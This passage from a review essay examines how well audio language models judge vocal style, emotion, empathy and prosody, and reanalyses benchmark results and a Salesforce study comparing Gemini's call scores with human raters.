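Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs with the same sentence to pairs with different sentences. On style, Gemini's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.6% when the words differed, while human accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the models rely heavily on the text when judging style. On emphasis, Gemini was more accurate when the words differed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and an estimate that is not in the paper.

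| Judge | Style: same words | Style: different words | Style: different words, clear winner (estimate) | Emphasis: same words | Emphasis: different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86.0 | 85.3 | – | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8 | 36.6 | 74 | 43.5 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 83.6 | 33.2 | 78 | 40.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.2 | 26.4 | 72 | 34.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.6 | 32.9 | 63 | 39.2 | 34.0 |
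| SpeechJudge-7B | 65.6 | 21.5 | 61 | 30.8 | 35.1 |

The large drop on style probably also comes from the failure to call ties. The published averages imply that only about 360 of the 1,440 style pairs share a sentence. SpeechJudge-7B judged 65.6% of those pairs correctly, although it recognised only 1.7% of style ties. If half of the 360 had been ties, it could not have scored above about 53%, so ties must be much rarer among pairs with the same words, and there may be none. The human scores of 86.0% and 85.3% fit this explanation, because they match the human scores on clear winners and ties.

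The estimate assumes that every style tie has different words. If so, half of the 720 pairs with a clear winner share a sentence, and Gemini's accuracy on the other half must be about 74% to give its overall 79.0%. Its accuracy would then drop by about 10 points when the words differ, instead of 47, and GPT-4o Audio's would rise slightly. ParaPairAudioBench is therefore much weaker evidence that the models rely on words than the published comparison suggests.

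Jeon and colleagues suggest that emphasis is harder to judge when both recordings use the same words because they differ only in small changes of loudness, pitch and duration on one word, which the models have trouble detecting. Two different sentences also differ in overall rhythm and intonation, which may make the emphasis easier to detect. This explanation is plausible but untested. The advantage for different sentences is large only for Gemini and GPT-4o Audio, and it is reversed for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. An uneven distribution of ties could also explain part of the advantage.

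### When the words contradict the voice

Better evidence that models rely on words comes from recordings in which the words and the voice point to different answers. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built VoxParadox, a test made from 2,000 such synthetic clips. In one, a voice that does not sound happy says, "At this moment, I can honestly say I'm happy," and the model has to choose the speaker's emotion from four options. In other clips, the words misstate the speaker's age, the intonation or the number of people talking.

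GPT-4o Audio's answers matched the voice 8.6% of the time and the words 81.6% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 24.7% and 60.5%. On emotion alone, GPT-4o Audio's answers never matched the voice, and Gemini's did 6% of the time.

On a sample of 200 clips, people's answers matched the voice 80.9% of the time, but only 60.9% of the time on emotion, so the intended emotion was not always clear. The comparison also favours people, because Pang and colleagues told them to judge the vocal delivery but asked the models how the speaker felt. Someone who believed the speaker's words could reasonably answer "happy" to that question.

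However, a clearer prompt may not be enough. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), the emotion predictions of four spoken language models followed the words even when the models were instructed to ignore them.

Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and loudness. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%. The model could evidently detect some of the vocal cues but did not use them when the words were intelligible.

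*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses less contrived material. Its benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 questions about emotion in existing recordings. It tests four situations separately: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that match, words and voice that conflict, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

When the wording was neutral, as in "It's eleven o'clock", Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion in the voice 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing. Many of its wrong answers were "neutral". Adding a transcript raised its accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript contained no information about the emotion.

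The conflicting clips were mostly sarcastic lines from television. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion in 36.9% of them from audio alone, slightly less than the 39.0% it would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. It seemed to detect the conflict but labelled most of the clips as ridicule or frustration, even when the speaker was sad or disgusted. On laughs and sighs, which contain no words, it scored 15.7%, close to uniform guessing.

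Chen and colleagues compare the models with several kinds of guessing but not with human listeners, so it is hard to tell how difficult the clips are. The results still matter for empathy scores. A judge with these tendencies could rate a brisk "I'm so sorry" as comforting because of the words, or rate a gentle reading of a practical sentence as neutral.

Some newer models use the voice much more. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) compared models' accuracy on original recordings and on synthetic readings of the same words. On questions about a whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or identity, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.7 points higher with the original voice, and 19 open models scored an average of 9.8 points higher. On questions about patterns within a recording, such as stress and intonation, the gains were 26.4 and 3.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about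 75% of both kinds of question correctly. The VoxParadox and LISTEN results for Gemini 2.5 therefore may not hold for its successors.

Recent models can still do poorly, though. Park and colleagues paired angry with neutral recordings of sentences whose words carry no emotion, and counted the angry clip as correct. Gemini 3 Flash chose it at least 90% of the time. gpt-audio-1.5 chose it 54% of the time when the clips were joined and 34% when they were separate, compared with 50% for guessing.

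### Judging whether a translation keeps its emotion

A recording and its translation use different words, so a judge comparing their emotion has to consider more than the text. *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of making this comparison, using translations between Chinese and English. People and models rated from 1 to 5 how well the translated speech preserved the original emotion.

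One judge listened to both recordings. Another read long descriptions of them written by an audio model. The third read one-sentence summaries of the emotion, which a text model extracted from those descriptions after being told not to infer emotion from the words alone. The table compares each judge with the average human rating, and individual people with one another.

| Rater | Spearman correlation | Within half a point | Average error |
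|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 0.584 | 44% | 0.59 |
| Judge reading short summaries | 0.515 | 57% | 0.73 |
| Judge reading full descriptions | 0.047 | 41% | 1.11 |
| Judge listening directly | 0.044 | 50% | 0.99 |

The direct listener was within half a point of the human average on half of the pairs, but its scores were almost unrelated to people's judgments of which translations had kept the emotion. The summaries worked far better, even though they came from the same descriptions that failed when the judge was given them in full. The extra detail seems to have made its judgments worse.

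The summary judge's 0.515 is encouraging, but it overstates how close the judge is to human performance, because Cheng and colleagues removed pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed and compared the judge with an average rating rather than one person's. The published p-value implies that only about 60 of the original 160 pairs remained for this test, which gives a rough 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.68.

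An inaccurate description can mislead even a judge that also receives the recording. Park and colleagues gave judges recordings along with descriptions that contained the wrong emotion label. Gemini 3 Flash identified 47% of the emotions from audio alone but 10% with the misleading descriptions, and three of the other five judges identified none with those descriptions.

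## Same words in a different tone: the counterfactual audit

To judge a spoken reply, a model has to recognise the emotion in the user's recording and decide which reply suits a person who sounds that way. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested these abilities separately and together. In their method, which they call a counterfactual audit, the user's words stay the same but the tone changes, and the better reply changes with it. The best judge chose the right reply to a single remark 65% of the time. In longer conversations, no judge did much better than guessing.

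### How the audit works

*ParaS2S* illustrates the design with the sentence "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." The speaker sounds happy in one recording and angry in another. A cheerful reply about how exciting the new shops and restaurants will be suits the happy speaker, while a reply that apologises and asks what worries the user about the mall suits the angry one.

A transcript judge receives the same input in both cases. Whether it always picks the cheerful reply or always picks the apology, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50%. A speech judge that ignores the tone also scores 50%, and only a judge that uses the user's voice can do better.

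The reply's own delivery matters much less here, because the two replies are worded differently. A judge could pass the audit without being able to tell a slow reading of a condolence from a brisk one.

Miller and colleagues built 189 single-remark items from emotionally neutral sentences, each spoken in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. An OpenAI speech synthesiser produced the user's recordings. A Gemini model was instructed to write replies that reflected the emotion without naming it.

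In the normal test, the judge receives one recording of a sentence and two spoken replies, and picks the more appropriate one. In the matching test, it receives two recordings of the same sentence in different tones, along with both replies, and decides which reply goes with which recording. Guessing scores 50% on either test. Matching isn't possible in ordinary use, since a real user says the sentence only once, but it shows whether the judge can detect the difference in tone at all.

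The audit also has 500 pairs of longer conversations of about ten turns each. In one pair, the user asks for an inexpensive seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find one. The user moves on to Chinese restaurants and hotels, and eventually gets a mixed answer about whether a guest house has clean bathrooms. In one version, the user sounds frazzled from the failed seafood search onwards, so the final reply should acknowledge that failure. In the other, the user sounds happy until the last remark, so the reply should apologise for the unclear answer about the bathrooms. The judge has to work out when the user's mood changed and what changed it.

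### Judges compared with listeners

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for six of the eleven judges. For single remarks, the prompt told the judge to consider only the tone of voice. For conversations, it said that the user's tone changes at some point and told the judge to consider when and why.

| Judge | Single remark: normal | Single remark: matching | Conversation: normal | Conversation: matching |
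|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median listener | 63 | – | 90 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Nova 2 Pro (Amazon) | 58.4 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |

The Gemini models did well at matching single remarks, so they could evidently detect the difference in tone. They did much worse when given one recording at a time. The other judges in the table were close to chance on most of the tests.

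The single-remark results can't show that judges are worse than people. Seven students scored between 54% and 72% on the normal test, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. An eighth listener, one of the paper's authors who had not built the task, got all 25 items right. The emotions therefore seem audible to someone who listens very carefully, but most people often missed them or chose a different reply. This also casts some doubt on the answer key, which assumes that each recording conveys the emotion the synthesiser was supposed to produce.

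The conversations provide much stronger evidence. All five listeners scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while the best judge scored 54.5% (95% interval: 51.4% to 57.6%). Listeners could read a transcript as they listened and the judges could not, but when Miller and colleagues gave five of the judges the same transcripts, the best score was only 55.9%. A preference for the first reply does not explain the gap either. Gemini 3 Pro picked the first reply 59.9% of the time, so it could still have scored up to 90%.

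### Recognising the emotion and choosing the reply

Miller and colleagues used two simpler tests, which they call probes, to find out where the judges went wrong. In the perception probe, the judge is given the user's recording and chooses which of two emotions it conveys. In the response probe, the judge is given the user's words and the correct emotion as text, and chooses a reply. A further test repeats the response probe but replaces the correct emotion with the judge's own answer from the perception probe. The table gives the results for single remarks when the judges were told to consider only tone.

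| Judge | Recognises the emotion | Chooses a reply, given the correct emotion | Chooses a reply, given its own answer | Normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o's main problem was recognising the emotion. The Gemini models were better at that, and nearly always chose the right reply when given the correct emotion in writing. Yet all three models scored lower on the normal test than when they named the emotion first and then chose a reply from text, by 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 18 for the other two.

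These differences measure the problem better than the drop from matching to the normal test, because matching is easier. In matching, the judge only has to tell which of two recordings sounds angrier. Signal detection theory, a standard account of such decisions, predicts that an unbiased listener who scores 91% with two recordings would score about 83% with one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3%, well below that, but not all of its 26-point drop is a failure to use what it detected.

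Miller and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro failed the normal test on 26% of the items where it had passed both probes. They conclude that it had the necessary abilities but did not combine them. However, some of those passes were probably lucky, because the perception probe has only two options. If Gemini 3 Pro recognised the emotion in 53% of the recordings and guessed the rest, it would get its actual score of 76.5%, and about 31% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. If it also guessed the reply to those recordings, it would get half of them wrong, which would account for about 15 of the 26 percentage points.

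A general preference for one of the replies may explain some of the other failures. A judge that prefers the same reply in both versions scores 50% on the normal test, but that preference can't determine its answers on the matching test, where it has to use both replies. Miller and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities and concluded that the pairs were balanced. But the median difference between paired replies was one point on both relevance and naturalness, which seems large enough to sway a judge that was unsure about the tone.

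The conversations were harder largely because judges had to work out what had upset the user, which is a problem for text judges too. When told that the user's tone would change, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 88.9% of the user's turns correctly. Each conversation has about five user turns, so it would mislabel at least one turn in nearly half of the conversations if its errors were independent. But even when given all the correct emotions in writing, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was close to chance at 52.3%. The gap between judges and listeners is real, but it reflects this reasoning as well as the use of tone.

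### A check with human speech

Synthetic voices might express emotion in ways that confuse a judge, so Miller and colleagues repeated the single-remark tests with recordings of human actors. They sorted each judge's results into eight groups, according to whether the judge had passed the normal test and each of the two probes. The sizes of these groups were similar for human and synthetic speech, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9 for every judge. Replacing the model that wrote the conversation items did not change the ranking of the judges.

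The check with human speech makes it unlikely that synthetic voices caused the pattern of errors. It is weaker evidence of how well judges handle clear human emotion, because Miller and colleagues had replaced these recordings after finding that the actors' emotions were often ambiguous. The check also covers only single remarks, so the stronger result, on conversations, still depends on synthetic speech.

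### The effect of the instructions

The basic prompt asked which reply was "more appropriate for the conversation" based on user experience. Miller and colleagues also tested adding a mild instruction to focus on tone of voice, and a stronger one to focus only on tone, not words. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on single remarks.

| Test | Basic prompt | Focus on tone | Focus only on tone |
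|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test | 55.2 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Recognises the emotion | 74.0 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| Chooses a reply, given the correct emotion | 82.8 | 90.7 | 96.6 |

The stronger instruction raised the normal score by about 10 points but barely affected how well the judge recognised emotions. It had a larger effect on how the judge chose a reply when the emotion was given in writing, so it seems to have worked mostly by changing the judge's criterion. Under the basic prompt, a judge could reasonably prefer a more useful reply to one that suited the user's mood. Part of what looks like an inability to use tone may therefore come from a vague rubric. The instruction did not help GPT-4o, which scored 54.2% without it and 53.8% with it.

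More specific instructions helped with the conversations, but only in the matching test. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.6% with the basic prompt, 48.2% when told to focus only on tone, and 79.4% when told that the user's mood changes and that it should look for the cause. The last instruction gives the judge a lot of information about how the test works, whereas a developer scoring real conversations would not know in advance whether the user's mood had changed.

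These experiments changed what the judge had to consider, but no published experiment seems to test whether a speech judge's empathy or expressiveness scores change when a developer rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. The closest is *JASTIN* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a general audio judge on many paraphrases of each task description and reports that its scores stay consistent when the prompt is reworded. Because the judge was trained for this consistency, the result does not carry over to a general-purpose model such as Gemini.

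Results from other kinds of judging are mixed:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two text judges ten questions under two prompts with the same meaning, 20 times each. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.
- *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics for GPT-4o-mini. Scores changed most with methods that relied directly on the rubric as written, and less with methods that adjusted the scores afterwards.
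- *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested three versions of a rubric for judging whether audio models' answers are grounded. Agreement with people ranged from 86.4% to 90.1%.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that gives text judges 880 items under two wordings each, notes that a judge may give conflicting answers to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues found with speech models. A developer should therefore run each version of a rubric more than once to get a baseline for this variation before attributing a change in scores to the wording.

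### Training on identical sentences: ParaS2S

The Gemini judges in the audit did better when they named the emotion first and then chose a reply from text. *ParaS2S* uses specialised classifiers for the first step, which recognise a user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. Its PolyTone training uses recordings of the same sentences in different styles, so the classifiers can't learn to infer the style from the words.

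The finished judge first uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the user's remark and the reply. The classifiers label the user's voice, and another audio model describes the tone of the reply in a few words. A text model, GPT-4.1, then uses all this to score, from 1 to 5, how well the reply fits the user's words and voice.

The developers compared these scores with those of three human experts on 200 prompts for each of the four categories. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the two categories that matter most for empathy, and the average over all four.

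| Judge | Emotion | Sarcasm | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio, listening directly | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| Text model with labels, ordinary training | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| Text model with labels, PolyTone training | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Text model with the correct user labels | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| The same, without the reply's tone | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement over gpt-audio came from passing labels to a text model. PolyTone training added 0.022 to the average, with larger gains on emotion (0.039) and sarcasm (0.034). Scores were still lower than with the correct labels, which shows that recognising the user's emotion remains a weak point.

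In the last row, the text model had the correct user labels but no information about how the reply sounded, and its agreement with the experts still reached 0.757. Adding a description of the reply's tone raised this by only 0.019, and adding an emotion label for the reply instead lowered it to 0.731. The developers suggest that a tone such as "reassuring" or "apologetic" doesn't correspond well to any basic emotion. Most of the agreement evidently came from whether the reply's words suited the user, which matters for anyone who wants to score a reply's delivery.

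These correlations are probably higher than they would be on ordinary replies. The test included deliberately bad replies, which the experts scored about 1.3 out of 5 on average, and the developers left out cases where all three experts disagreed. The developers don't report how closely the experts' scores correlated with one another, so there is no human figure to compare with 0.723.

Another part of the experiment does isolate delivery. Four speech synthesisers, from flat to highly expressive, read the same replies, and the judge ranked them in the same order as the experts did. A random ranking would match the experts' order only one time in 24. But the judge's average scores were much closer together, ranging from 4.46 to 4.65, while the experts' ranged from 3.97 to 4.47.

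The developers also used the judge to train a voice assistant, Kimi-Audio. Because the full judge was too slow, they trained a smaller reward model to reproduce its scores. Ten people from outside the expert group then rated how naturally the replies fitted the user's remarks. The average rating was 2.70 for the original assistant, 4.00 after training on example replies, and 4.30 after further training with the reward model. The last increase is good evidence that the scores were useful for training, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from better delivery, because the training could also improve the words.

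### Writing out acoustic measurements: TRACE

TRACE gives a text model written measurements of how each reply sounds. To test it, Chandra and colleagues collected new human judgments for two existing sets of reply pairs. Raters compared the two replies in each pair separately on content, voice quality and delivery, with "both good" and "both bad" among the options, then gave an overall verdict.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human rater, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, is for a judge that always answers "both bad".

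| Judge | SpeakBench: delivery | SpeakBench: overall | S2S-Arena: delivery | S2S-Arena: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech judge | 21.4 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
| Transcript judge | 29.8 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| TRACE | 39.6 | 68.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Second human rating | 82.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Always "both bad" | 77.1 | 17.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 |

TRACE agreed with people more often than the other two judges did, both on delivery and overall. On delivery, however, it did worse than a judge that ignores the replies and always answers "both bad". People considered both deliveries bad in 383 of the 497 SpeakBench pairs (77%), and TRACE often disagreed. The human ratings do contain more information than that constant answer. If both sets of ratings used the labels in the same proportions, their 82% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53.

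TRACE's overall score on S2S-Arena is also no better than the constant answer. Much of its lead over the other judges there came from answering "both bad" more often. When people rejected both replies, TRACE named a winner 48.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the speech judge. But when people preferred one reply, TRACE identified it less often than the speech judge did (73.5% against 86.7%). When the three verdicts were combined by simple majority vote instead, TRACE's overall agreement fell from 57.0% to 40.4%, only about 3 points above the speech judge under the same rule.

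Chandra and colleagues then removed one group of measurements at a time. Without pitch, loudness and pace, agreement on delivery changed from 39.6% to 38.9% on SpeakBench and from 48.1% to 49.7% on S2S-Arena. They estimate that random variation between runs is about 3 points, so these measurements made no detectable difference. Removing the emotion label had a larger but inconsistent effect, raising agreement on delivery to 46.2% on SpeakBench and lowering it to 32.8% on S2S-Arena.

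TRACE also lacks the information needed to pass the counterfactual audit. It measures only the replies, and the text model receives the user's side of the exchange as text. Unless that text described the user's tone, TRACE would get the same input for the happy and angry remarks about the mall. A developer could add an emotion label for the user, as *ParaS2S* does, but the score would then depend on how accurately the classifier recognised the emotion.

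## Scoring customer-service calls beside three human raters: the Salesforce study

The business-software company Salesforce already uses Gemini to score recordings of its customer-support voice agent. Sayyad and colleagues, who work there, tested whether these scores could replace a human rater's. They conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves like a fourth rater alongside three people on five of eight qualities. One of the five is the naturalness of prosody, the quality closest to expressiveness, but the three people agreed so little about it that matching them is weak evidence that Gemini can judge it.

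### The calls and the raters

The test set has 209 recordings. Of these, 152 are conversations between the voice agent and callers with American, Indian, British, French or Italian accents. In 69 of these conversations, compression degrades the sound and the caller makes the agent's job harder, for example by whispering, speaking very fast or interrupting. The other 57 recordings are copies of good calls that the researchers damaged on purpose, for instance by adding noise or inserting a silence.

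Three contractors who had never used the product rated every recording from 1 to 5 on all eight qualities. They first scored five calls separately, then met to agree on how to read the rubric. They did not know which recordings were damaged and never saw Gemini's scores. Gemini received the stereo recording and Salesforce's production prompts, and gave one score for each quality.

None of the eight qualities is empathy. The prosody rubric comes closest, since a 5 requires natural pitch, rhythm, stress and emotional expressiveness.

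### Agreement on the eight qualities

Sayyad and colleagues base their case mainly on two results. On five qualities, the average Spearman correlation between Gemini and each rater was within 0.07 of the average correlation between pairs of raters. On six qualities, Gemini's score was within one point of the raters' average for at least 60% of the recordings. The table gives both results, and its last column, calculated from the published counts, is for a hypothetical judge that gives every recording a 5.

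| Quality | Human average | Human-human correlation | Gemini-human correlation | Gemini within one point | "Always 5" within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 4.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 66.5% | 91.4% |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| Overall fidelity | 4.38 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 43.5% | 84.2% |
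| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 4.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 48.8% | 66.5% |
| Naturalness of prosody | 3.94 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| Sound quality during interruptions | 3.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 60.3% | 26.8% |

The researchers chose the 0.07 limit after seeing the data, because the fifth-closest quality had a gap of 0.07 and the sixth a gap of 0.12. At that limit, a judge whose scores were unrelated to people's would pass only on speech clarity, so the test is informative. But at a limit of 0.12, that judge would pass on five qualities and Gemini on six. The limit is also small compared with the uncertainty, since a single correlation across 209 recordings has a standard error of about 0.07.

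### Matching raters who barely agree

On prosody, the correlations between pairs of the three raters were 0.05, 0.07 and 0.19. One rater's scores averaged 4.60, and the other two raters' averaged 3.56 and 3.67. All three scores were within a point of each other on only 52% of the recordings.

The raters' average correlation was 0.11, so one person's ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in another's. By the Spearman–Brown formula, Salesforce would need to average about 32 such raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. Gemini met the standard of a single extra rater of this kind, who would add very little reliability.

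As with the StyleSet role-plays, noise in the human scores limits how high Gemini's correlation can go. The limit here is √0.11, or about 0.33. Gemini's correlation of 0.08 is about a quarter of that, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63% of the corresponding limit on the role-plays. The Salesforce correlation is very uncertain, though, with a published 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.28.

The prosody result also depends on the damaged clips. On the 152 ordinary conversations alone, the human-human correlation was 0.14 and Gemini's was 0.06. The gap of 0.08 is just over the limit, so prosody no longer passes. Five of the eight qualities still pass, as Sayyad and colleagues report, but only because audio clarity now passes in place of prosody.

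Matching the level of agreement between human raters means much more when that level is high. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), eight people listened to 40 clips and decided whether a voice assistant was speaking gibberish. Pairs of listeners had an average kappa of 0.76, and Gemini, working from transcripts, had a kappa of 0.80 with the majority verdict. This result shows that Gemini could do the task, though gibberish is far easier to judge than prosody.

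Gemini's prosody scores were within one point of the human average 67.5% of the time, which is not strong evidence either. Based on the published counts, a judge that always answered 4 would be that close between 60% and 99% of the time, very probably more often than Gemini.

Gemini was also compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is easier to agree with than one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) demonstrates this problem using ratings of computer-written code summaries. On the summaries where human raters agreed least, their agreement with each other was near zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their pooled rating was 0.41 to 0.45. When a human rater was compared with the pooled rating instead, that person's agreement was higher by a similar amount.

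A fairer test would compare each Salesforce rater with the average of the other two, then do the same for Gemini. *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (2026) sets a similar human baseline for qualities such as warmth and confidence by comparing each listener with all the others.

### Ratings crowded at the top of the scale

Agreement in the table is highest for the handling of accents, where Gemini scored within one point of the human average on 92.3% of recordings. But the human raters' average was at least 4 on 203 of the 209 recordings, and 4.88 overall. A judge that received no audio and always answered 5 would therefore be within one point on 97.1% of recordings.

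This constant judge beats Gemini on four of the eight qualities. Its largest lead is on overall fidelity, partly because Gemini rated that quality on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to 1, 3 and 5. Gemini's only clear advantage is on sound quality during interruptions, where human scores varied most. It has a smaller advantage on prosody.

Sayyad and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They attribute the near-zero correlations and Krippendorff's alphas to the kappa paradox, since nearly every score is a 4 or 5, rather than to real disagreement. For such qualities, they therefore prefer to measure the share of scores within one point of each other. They add that most real calls are this good, so a judge that works on good calls is useful in practice.

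The Salesforce study's argument about the raters holds for accents. Two of the three raters gave average scores of 4.95 and 4.98, which left almost no differences to rank. The audio clarity scores also support the argument. The correlation between human raters was 0.47 with the damaged clips included and only 0.07 without them, so the same people agreed reasonably well once the recordings were different enough.

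The argument works less well for speech clarity. The researchers cite the 90.9% as a sign that the human panel agreed on most recordings, but that figure compares Gemini with the panel's average. The three raters disagreed about how to use the scale. Their individual averages were 3.74, 4.71 and 4.85, and all three were within a point of each other on only 50.7% of the recordings. Prosody scores were not especially clustered either, since the human average was below 4 on 84 of the 209 recordings.

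A further difficulty with the reply is that if the calls are too similar to show whether the human raters can tell good from bad, they can't show whether Gemini can either. Salesforce could fix this by adding calls in which the agent sounds bored, rushed or cold. The 57 damaged clips do not help, because the damage affects the signal or the timing of the speech and leaves the agent's manner mostly unchanged.

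### Clipping and the prosody score

The damaged clips show how Gemini's scores respond to technical faults. One of the six faults was clipping, which flattens the peaks of the sound wave and adds distortion. Sayyad and colleagues compared eight clipped calls with the originals and counted how often each score fell by at least a point. For the human scores, they used the average of the three raters' scores.

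The distortion lowered the human score for audio clarity on all eight calls but did not lower Gemini's on any. Gemini instead lowered its scores for prosody and overall fidelity on four calls each, while the human scores for these did not fall on any call. The researchers suggest that Gemini detected the distortion but treated it as unnatural delivery, while people treated it as a bad recording.

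The evidence that Gemini missed the loss of audio clarity is stronger than the evidence for the difference on prosody. The clarity difference is one of only two, out of 48 combinations of fault and quality, that remain significant in a test that accounts for Gemini and the panel rating the same clips. The other is that heavy noise lowered people's scores for the pronunciation of names and numbers on all eight calls and Gemini's on none. The difference on prosody is not significant in that test, because a split of four to none in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight if Gemini and the panel were equally sensitive.

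Some of the lower prosody scores may also be random variation. Gemini's prosody score fell on two of eight calls after the researchers inserted a silence of less than a second, and on three of eight after they replaced a single vowel. They report no repeat scores for undamaged calls, which would show how often the score drops by a point when the audio hasn't changed. A single score also moves by a full point more easily than an average of three does.

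Even so, if Gemini does confuse distortion with delivery, a fault in the recording equipment could lower the prosody score of a voice that had not changed, misleading anyone who tracks expressiveness over time. Ordinary software can easily detect clipping, and the researchers recommend using it to send affected calls to people.

The study's third argument for Gemini is that it was at least as sensitive as people on 45 of the 48 combinations. On 41 of those, the researchers found no significant difference, but they acknowledge that they could easily have missed a real one because each comparison used at most eight calls.

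### Replacing the judge with a newer model

Sayyad and colleagues then had two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the same recordings with the same prompts.

| Judge | Prosody: correlation with humans | Prosody: within one point | Audio clarity: correlation with humans | Audio clarity: within one point | Caller's pace: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 89.0% | 48.8% |
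| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.13 | 92.3% | 0.21 | 82.3% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 67.0% | 0.20 | 34.9% | 37.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings by audio clarity about as well as the other two models did, but it scored them far more strictly, averaging 2.81 compared with 4.33 from people. The researchers suggest sending a call to human raters when Gemini scores its audio clarity below 4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, that rule would probably send them most calls.

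Gemini 3.5 Flash had the opposite result on prosody, where its share of scores within one point of the human scores rose to 92.3%, but its correlation with them was still only 0.13. Its average of 3.86 was close to the human average of 3.94, so it may have just given most calls a 4. A developer who looked only at the share within one point would think the new model was much better at judging prosody.

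By the study's own count, the newer models did no better on correlation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each came within 0.07 of the correlation between human raters on five qualities, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on four. However, this count also treats a model as failing if its correlation with the raters is more than 0.07 above their correlation with each other. Three of Gemini 3.5 Flash's four failures are of this kind. On sound quality during interruptions, its correlation with the raters was 0.40, compared with 0.25 between the raters and 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models were probably better at ranking calls on that quality, but this isn't evidence about how well they judge expressiveness.

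The researchers conclude that a team should rescore a small sample before switching models and compare the scores themselves as well as the rankings. A few dozen calls would reveal a shift of a point and a half, but would be too few to check the ranking of prosody, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 calls.

A developer's judge may also change without the developer choosing a new one. Since October 8, 2026, Google (2026) has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a company that validated the older model and didn't change its software would now be using scores from a model it never tested. Google has also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users since September 18, so a company that wasn't already using them can't adopt the judge that provides most of the Salesforce evidence.

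*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on telecom and retail conversations, using three configurations. Reliability depended on which quality was being rated and which configuration was used.

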